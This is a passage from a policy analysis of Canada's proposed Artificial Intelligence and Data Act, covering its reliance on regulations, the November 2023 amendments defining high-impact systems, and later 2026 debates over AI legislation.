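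| Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau | Central, along with weak enforcement | Independent, well-resourced regulators |
| Lamb | His main objection to AIDA, made briefly | Consultation, parliamentary review and a government analysis |
| Konikoff and colleagues | One of three main themes | Key definitions in the act |
| Canadian Bar Association | Marginal | An independent commissioner and more detail in the act, with regulations as a fallback for the advisory committee |

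Fraser's remedies would not necessarily have reduced delegation, and one might have relied on it. The bar section's plan for recognising foreign rules would have let the minister or the commissioner decide which countries' laws were similar enough to Canada's. The section modelled this on a regulation under the anti-spam law that exempts messages sent to listed countries if they comply with those countries' laws. Cabinet can update such a list by regulation as foreign laws change.

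## The case for using regulations, and what the 2023 amendments changed

The government's main reason for leaving so much of AIDA to regulations was that AI was changing too quickly for an act of Parliament to keep up. ISED, the department responsible for the bill, made this case most fully in a companion document published in March 2023. AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* is an unofficial copy of it. MPs had complained in debate that the bill lacked substance, and the law firm McMillan suggested that ISED might have published the document in response.

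### Speed, standards and consultation

ISED wrote that defining high-impact systems by regulation would let it identify precisely which systems needed rules, keep those rules compatible with foreign ones such as the EU AI Act, and update them as the technology advanced. Todd Bailey, a witness who supported this approach, told MPs that if they put the rules in the act, "you would always be chasing the technology". He was probably speaking in the first half of 2023, because he said in the same answer, published by openparliament.ca, that nobody had known what ChatGPT was six months earlier.

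ChatGPT was a good example for him to choose. OpenAI released it in November 2022, five months after the government introduced AIDA, and a detailed act written that June might well have contained nothing useful about general-purpose chatbots. The European Union had this problem with its much more detailed bill, which it was already having to adapt to generative AI.

But the argument about speed justifies some of AIDA's gaps better than others. A method for testing AI systems may be out of date within a year or two, so it makes sense to put it in a regulation that cabinet can replace. The uses of AI that worried the government were changing much more slowly. In the companion document, ISED named four kinds of system that interested it: systems that screen people for jobs or services, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour on a large scale (such as those that recommend online content),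 and systems critical to health and safety. It also listed seven factors for deciding what was high-impact, including how severe the harm could be, how widely people used the system, whether they could realistically opt out, and whether another law already covered the risk. ISED could probably have put most of this in the bill, nine months earlier.

In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Momin Malik, a data scientist, said that statistical machine learning had been at the core of AI's successes for 20 or 30 years, so legislators could regulate its goals, processes and outcomes, whatever models came next. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal MP at the same meeting, thought it would be impractical for the government to predict every use. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, disagreed, because organisations were already using AI in settings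 such as education and health care and Parliament could start with those uses. Turnbull was right that no list would be complete, but an incomplete list is still useful if cabinet can add to it.

The argument about international standards was stronger. ISED planned to base the detailed requirements on these standards, many of which were unfinished in 2023. Philip Dawson had advised ISED on AI policy until the month before the bill appeared. Interviewed for *Businesses warn Ottawa's proposal for AI rules are too vague* (Hemmadi, 2023), he defended "skeletal legislation foreshadowing regulations". He wanted companies to start assessing their systems against existing standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so that the eventual regulations would not surprise them.

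The law firm BLG had given businesses similar advice in 2022. BLG thought the regulations might borrow from the federal government's directive on automated decisions, which requires impact assessments and measures such as human intervention and outside review. It called AIDA "a flexible framework", though it warned that the bill's responsibilities might discourage innovation and that the regulations could be complex.

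Finally, the government promised to consult people before making the regulations. ISED's timetable allowed two years after Bill C-27 became law: six months of consultation, twelve months to draft the regulations, three months of consultation on the drafts and three months before they came into force. The first rules would have arrived in 2025 at the earliest. Regulations would have made later changes faster, but would not have given Canada a quick response to ChatGPT.

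At the committee's 111th meeting, Turnbull said the regulations would involve "two years' worth of extensive consultations". In ISED's timetable, consultation took up only nine of the 24 months, and elsewhere in the document ISED gave the second round 60 days rather than three months. Turnbull also cited more than 300 meetings and consultations that the government had already held on Bill C-27, but didn't say how many came before the bill was written. Brad Vis, a Conservative MP, interrupted to say that the witnesses had called the consultation insufficient, not non-existent.

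Even two years of consultation would not have answered the objection that Parliament should make the main choices, because participants can give cabinet their views but cannot vote down a regulation.

### What businesses said in 2023

Hemmadi's article, published a month after the companion document, shows that the uncertainty worried companies as well as lawyers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Toronto AI company Cohere, said he had "no idea" whether AIDA would apply to its technology. Trevor Neiman of the Business Council of Canada, which represents the heads of the country's largest corporations, said "the who, what and how" were largely undefined. Sarah Goldfeder of General Motors worried that the bill might cover emergency braking, which motor vehicle law already regulated.

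These executives had an interest in lighter regulation, and none of them pointed to an investment that AIDA had stopped. Gomez feared that large fines would scare investors away, but Cohere had raised US$170 million and was reportedly discussing another round. AIDA also reserved its largest fines for criminal offences, which did not depend on the missing definition. Still, Gomez could not tell from the bill whether it covered Cohere, and an AI bill should make that clear to a company that builds text-generating AI.

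The companion document eased criticism only a little. The law firm Gowling WLG welcomed its "insight and clarity" in *Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, but Gomez found the seven factors too vague. Neiman called the document "helpful" but noted that it did not legally bind the Liberal government or any successor. The Business Council wanted MPs to pass the privacy part of Bill C-27 quickly and take more time over AIDA. In April, Sookman (2023) dismissed the document in *AIDA companion document overview and questions* as "information and marketing" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms.

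Events later in the year proved Neiman right. In the companion document, ISED had assured open-source developers that publishing a model would not by itself create obligations, because a model is not a complete AI system. Eight months later, the minister proposed duties for people who supply models for use in high-impact systems. The duties would have applied only to models supplied in international or interprovincial trade, so some researchers who shared models for free might have escaped them. But a developer who had relied on ISED's assurance would have had to reassess their obligations.

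### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the industry committee amendments that rewrote most of AIDA's main duties. The comparison by Austin and colleagues shows how the definition changed. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class listed in a schedule to the act. There were seven classes:

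- employment, including recruitment, pay, promotion and dismissal
- decisions about who receives services, which services, at what cost and in what order
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices for humans
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
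- police work

Cabinet could add, change or delete a class by regulation. Before doing so, it had to consider the risk of adverse effects on the economy, society and individuals, how severe and extensive those effects were, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already regulated the use adequately. The list no longer included ISED's earlier factor about opting out.

This arrangement undercuts the government's original defence that AIDA needed to leave the definition blank to stay flexible. Parliament would have voted on a first list, and cabinet could still have updated it quickly. The change did not satisfy everyone who wanted Parliament to decide, because a later cabinet could have removed hiring from the schedule without a vote in the House.

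The amendments also divided the duties among the companies in a supply chain. The 2022 text had distinguished suppliers from operators only in the duty to publish a description.

| Company's role | Main duties in the amended act | Left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a machine learning model for a high-impact system | Manage the training data, reduce the risk of bias and provide a model card, which describes the model to buyers | The content of those measures and of the card |
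| First supplies a high-impact system | Assess adverse effects, reduce risks, test the safeguards, allow human oversight, ensure reliability and write a manual | How to do most of this, and which oversight features to include |
| Operates a high-impact system | Reduce risks, test the safeguards, oversee the system, take users' feedback, publish a description, and stop and report if the system causes serious harm | How to do most of this, and extra contents for the description |
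| First supplies a general-purpose system | Assess adverse effects, reduce risks, test the safeguards, allow human oversight, describe the system, help the public identify AI-generated content and have an outside assessor check compliance | How to do most of this, and the assessor's qualifications |

In each row, cabinet could also add measures. A company would have had to meet eight conditions before first supplying a high-impact system. Six of them referred directly to regulations, and a seventh did so indirectly, through the rules on models. Only the duty to test the safeguards did not refer to regulations.

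Some of the new duties needed no regulations. If people might reasonably mistake an AI system for a human, its operator had to make sure they were told without delay that it was an AI system. If an operator found that its high-impact system had caused serious harm, it had to stop using the system until new safeguards were in place.

### The hiring software under the amended bill

The managers of the Halifax company that sells software for ranking job applicants would now have known their software was high-impact, because the first class in the schedule included recruitment and hiring. They already had a strong hint in March, when ISED cited a résumé-screening system that discriminated against women as an example of the harm AI can do.

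They would also have known which jobs were theirs and which were their customers'. Before selling the software, the company had to look for harm and bias in the software's intended and reasonably foreseeable uses, put safeguards in place and test them. It also had to build in ways for people to oversee the software, and give employers a manual. The public description became the employers' responsibility unless the company also ran the software for them.

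The amendments also treated updated software as a distinct system if the change could create different risks or weaken the safeguards, so the company had to repeat its checks before releasing it. Those checks might have caught an update that wrongly pushed qualified applicants down the list. If they missed it, the employers would have had to decide whether the applicants had suffered "serious harm", which the amended text did not define.

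The managers still would not have known which test for bias to use or how large a gap between men and women was acceptable. Cabinet also kept its power to decide what justified a difference. ISED had given some guidance on this in the companion document, with the example of income in lending decisions. Income often correlates with race and gender, but it is also relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. A lender could not use it simply as a stand-in for race or gender. Cabinet could have adopted a different test, and the managers might have spent a lot of money preparing for the wrong one.

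Under the amendments, the company could have started assigning staff, keeping records and looking for bias, but it could not have been sure that any of this was enough.

### From a missing definition to a disputed one

Barry Sookman had attacked the bill's delegation of power before the committee on the day the minister sent the amendments. In his December 2023 response to the amendments, he called the factors for adding new classes "a significant improvement", but noted that cabinet only had to consider them and could still add a use that another law already regulated well. The factors also did not apply to the seven initial classes.

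Fraser's main complaint was that all the key obligations still depended on regulations, with no principles to guide whoever wrote them. "All" is too strong, because the amended act told companies to assess, test, document and oversee their systems, and a court could have understood those words without regulations to define them. But he was right that cabinet would decide how demanding each duty was. A duty to reduce bias might require a short annual check or a large statistical study, and the act gave little indication of which Parliament intended.

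Sookman also called AIDA, as first introduced, "nothing but a shell of a law", which is very close to the "empty shell" description.

Most of Sookman's other objections concerned the amendments' content. He thought the seven classes were far too broad, particularly the one for services, which might cover insurance, banking and online shops. Under them, a system could be high-impact without posing any risk of harm. He still wanted specialist regulators, such as Health Canada and the banking supervisor, to handle AI in their own fields, and he thought Parliament should deal with online content in a separate law.

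Fraser argued that developers would still be unable to tell whether AIDA covered them. That was true for some services but not for hiring software. He had complained in November that the bill had no definition, and a month later that the definition was too wide. The two complaints are consistent, because a very broad class leaves cabinet to decide which systems in it face serious obligations. But the second is an ordinary policy disagreement, which MPs could have settled by amending the schedule.

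Sookman also warned that Canada was copying a European law whose wording was still being negotiated. He meant this as a reason not to rush AIDA through Parliament, but it is also a good reason to leave technical details to regulations, which cabinet could have written after the European text was final.

In a 2025 article, David Fraser and Sarah Anderson Dykema objected that AIDA treated generative, general-purpose AI as automatically high-risk. That is wrong about the amended text. The schedule did not list generative AI, and general-purpose systems had their own definition and duties. The amendments specified that a system could be both general-purpose and high-impact "at the same time", which would have been unnecessary if every general-purpose system were high-impact. A chatbot would have been high-impact if, for example, its maker intended employers to use it to screen résumés.

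Fraser and Dykema used the wrong label, but they were right that Canada would have been unusually strict. The duties for the two kinds of system were much alike, and in one respect the amendments were stricter on general-purpose systems, whose suppliers needed an outside assessor to check their compliance before release. Sookman had made a similar criticism in 2023. He wrote that under the EU's political agreement, the full set of rules applied only to general-purpose models that might pose systemic risks, starting with those trained using more than 10^25 computing operations. AIDA had no such threshold, so a small company's modest chatbot would have been subject to the same basic duties as the most powerful models.

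### Statute or regulation in 2026

In 2026 the industry committee studied how Canada should regulate AI, and two prominent witnesses advised it not to bring AIDA back. One was Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who testified on 23 March. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, Geist (2026) said that reviving Bill C-27 under a new name "would repeat the same mistake". He thought the bill was rushed and largely copied the EU. He recommended passing a modern privacy law first, then an AI Transparency Act that would require AI companies to publish their policies, disclose which works they had used to train large language models, and report government requests to remove content or target users.

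Geist's transparency act would be much narrower than AIDA, and Parliament could write most of the duties into the act itself. But the act would not require the Halifax company to test its software for bias.

Sookman told the committee that contract negotiations had slowed, and sometimes stopped, when the parties could not agree who should bear the risks of a law like AIDA. *AI Regulation in Canada* (Sookman, 2026) draws this evidence from his decades of negotiating technology contracts. It is more direct than the survey he cited in 2023, though he gave no figures or named examples. He also said that laws already in force caused delays, especially when Canadian rules differed from those in large markets such as the United States, which complicates his earlier case for a more detailed act.

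By this time he wanted Canada to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators, with new rules only where there was a clear need. He made an exception for increasingly autonomous frontier systems that might cause catastrophes, which he thought warranted caution. He still wanted Canadian law to be compatible with foreign law, but not with the EU AI Act, which Fraser and Dykema had treated as the main model a year earlier.

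The government has not clearly ruled out another AIDA. At a meeting of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 15 June, Bloc Québécois MP Gabriel Ste-Marie asked AI minister Evan Solomon whether he would introduce a bill similar to Part 3 of Bill C-27. Solomon replied by describing the jobs, training and investment in his new AI strategy. When Ste-Marie pressed him about oversight, he pointed to the government's social media and privacy bills. Earlier in the meeting, he had said the privacy bill would bring transparency when an algorithm makes a decision about someone's job. That could help an applicant ranked last by the Halifax software learn how an employer had used it, but AIDA would have gone further by making the company check the software for bias before selling it.

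The argument over delegation continued after AIDA with the social media bill, C-34. The bill would require companies that run AI chatbots to act "responsibly", with measures to reduce harmful content and protocols for users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called it an important first step, but told The Canadian Press that its effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Fraser had made much the same complaint about the bill four days earlier.

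Solomon affirmed in September that Canada would have a technology super-regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator*, 2026). The same month, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November, Canada signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with other governments and AI companies, including Cohere. Such a declaration does not create duties for companies under Canadian law, and the government had apparently still not introduced a separate AI bill.
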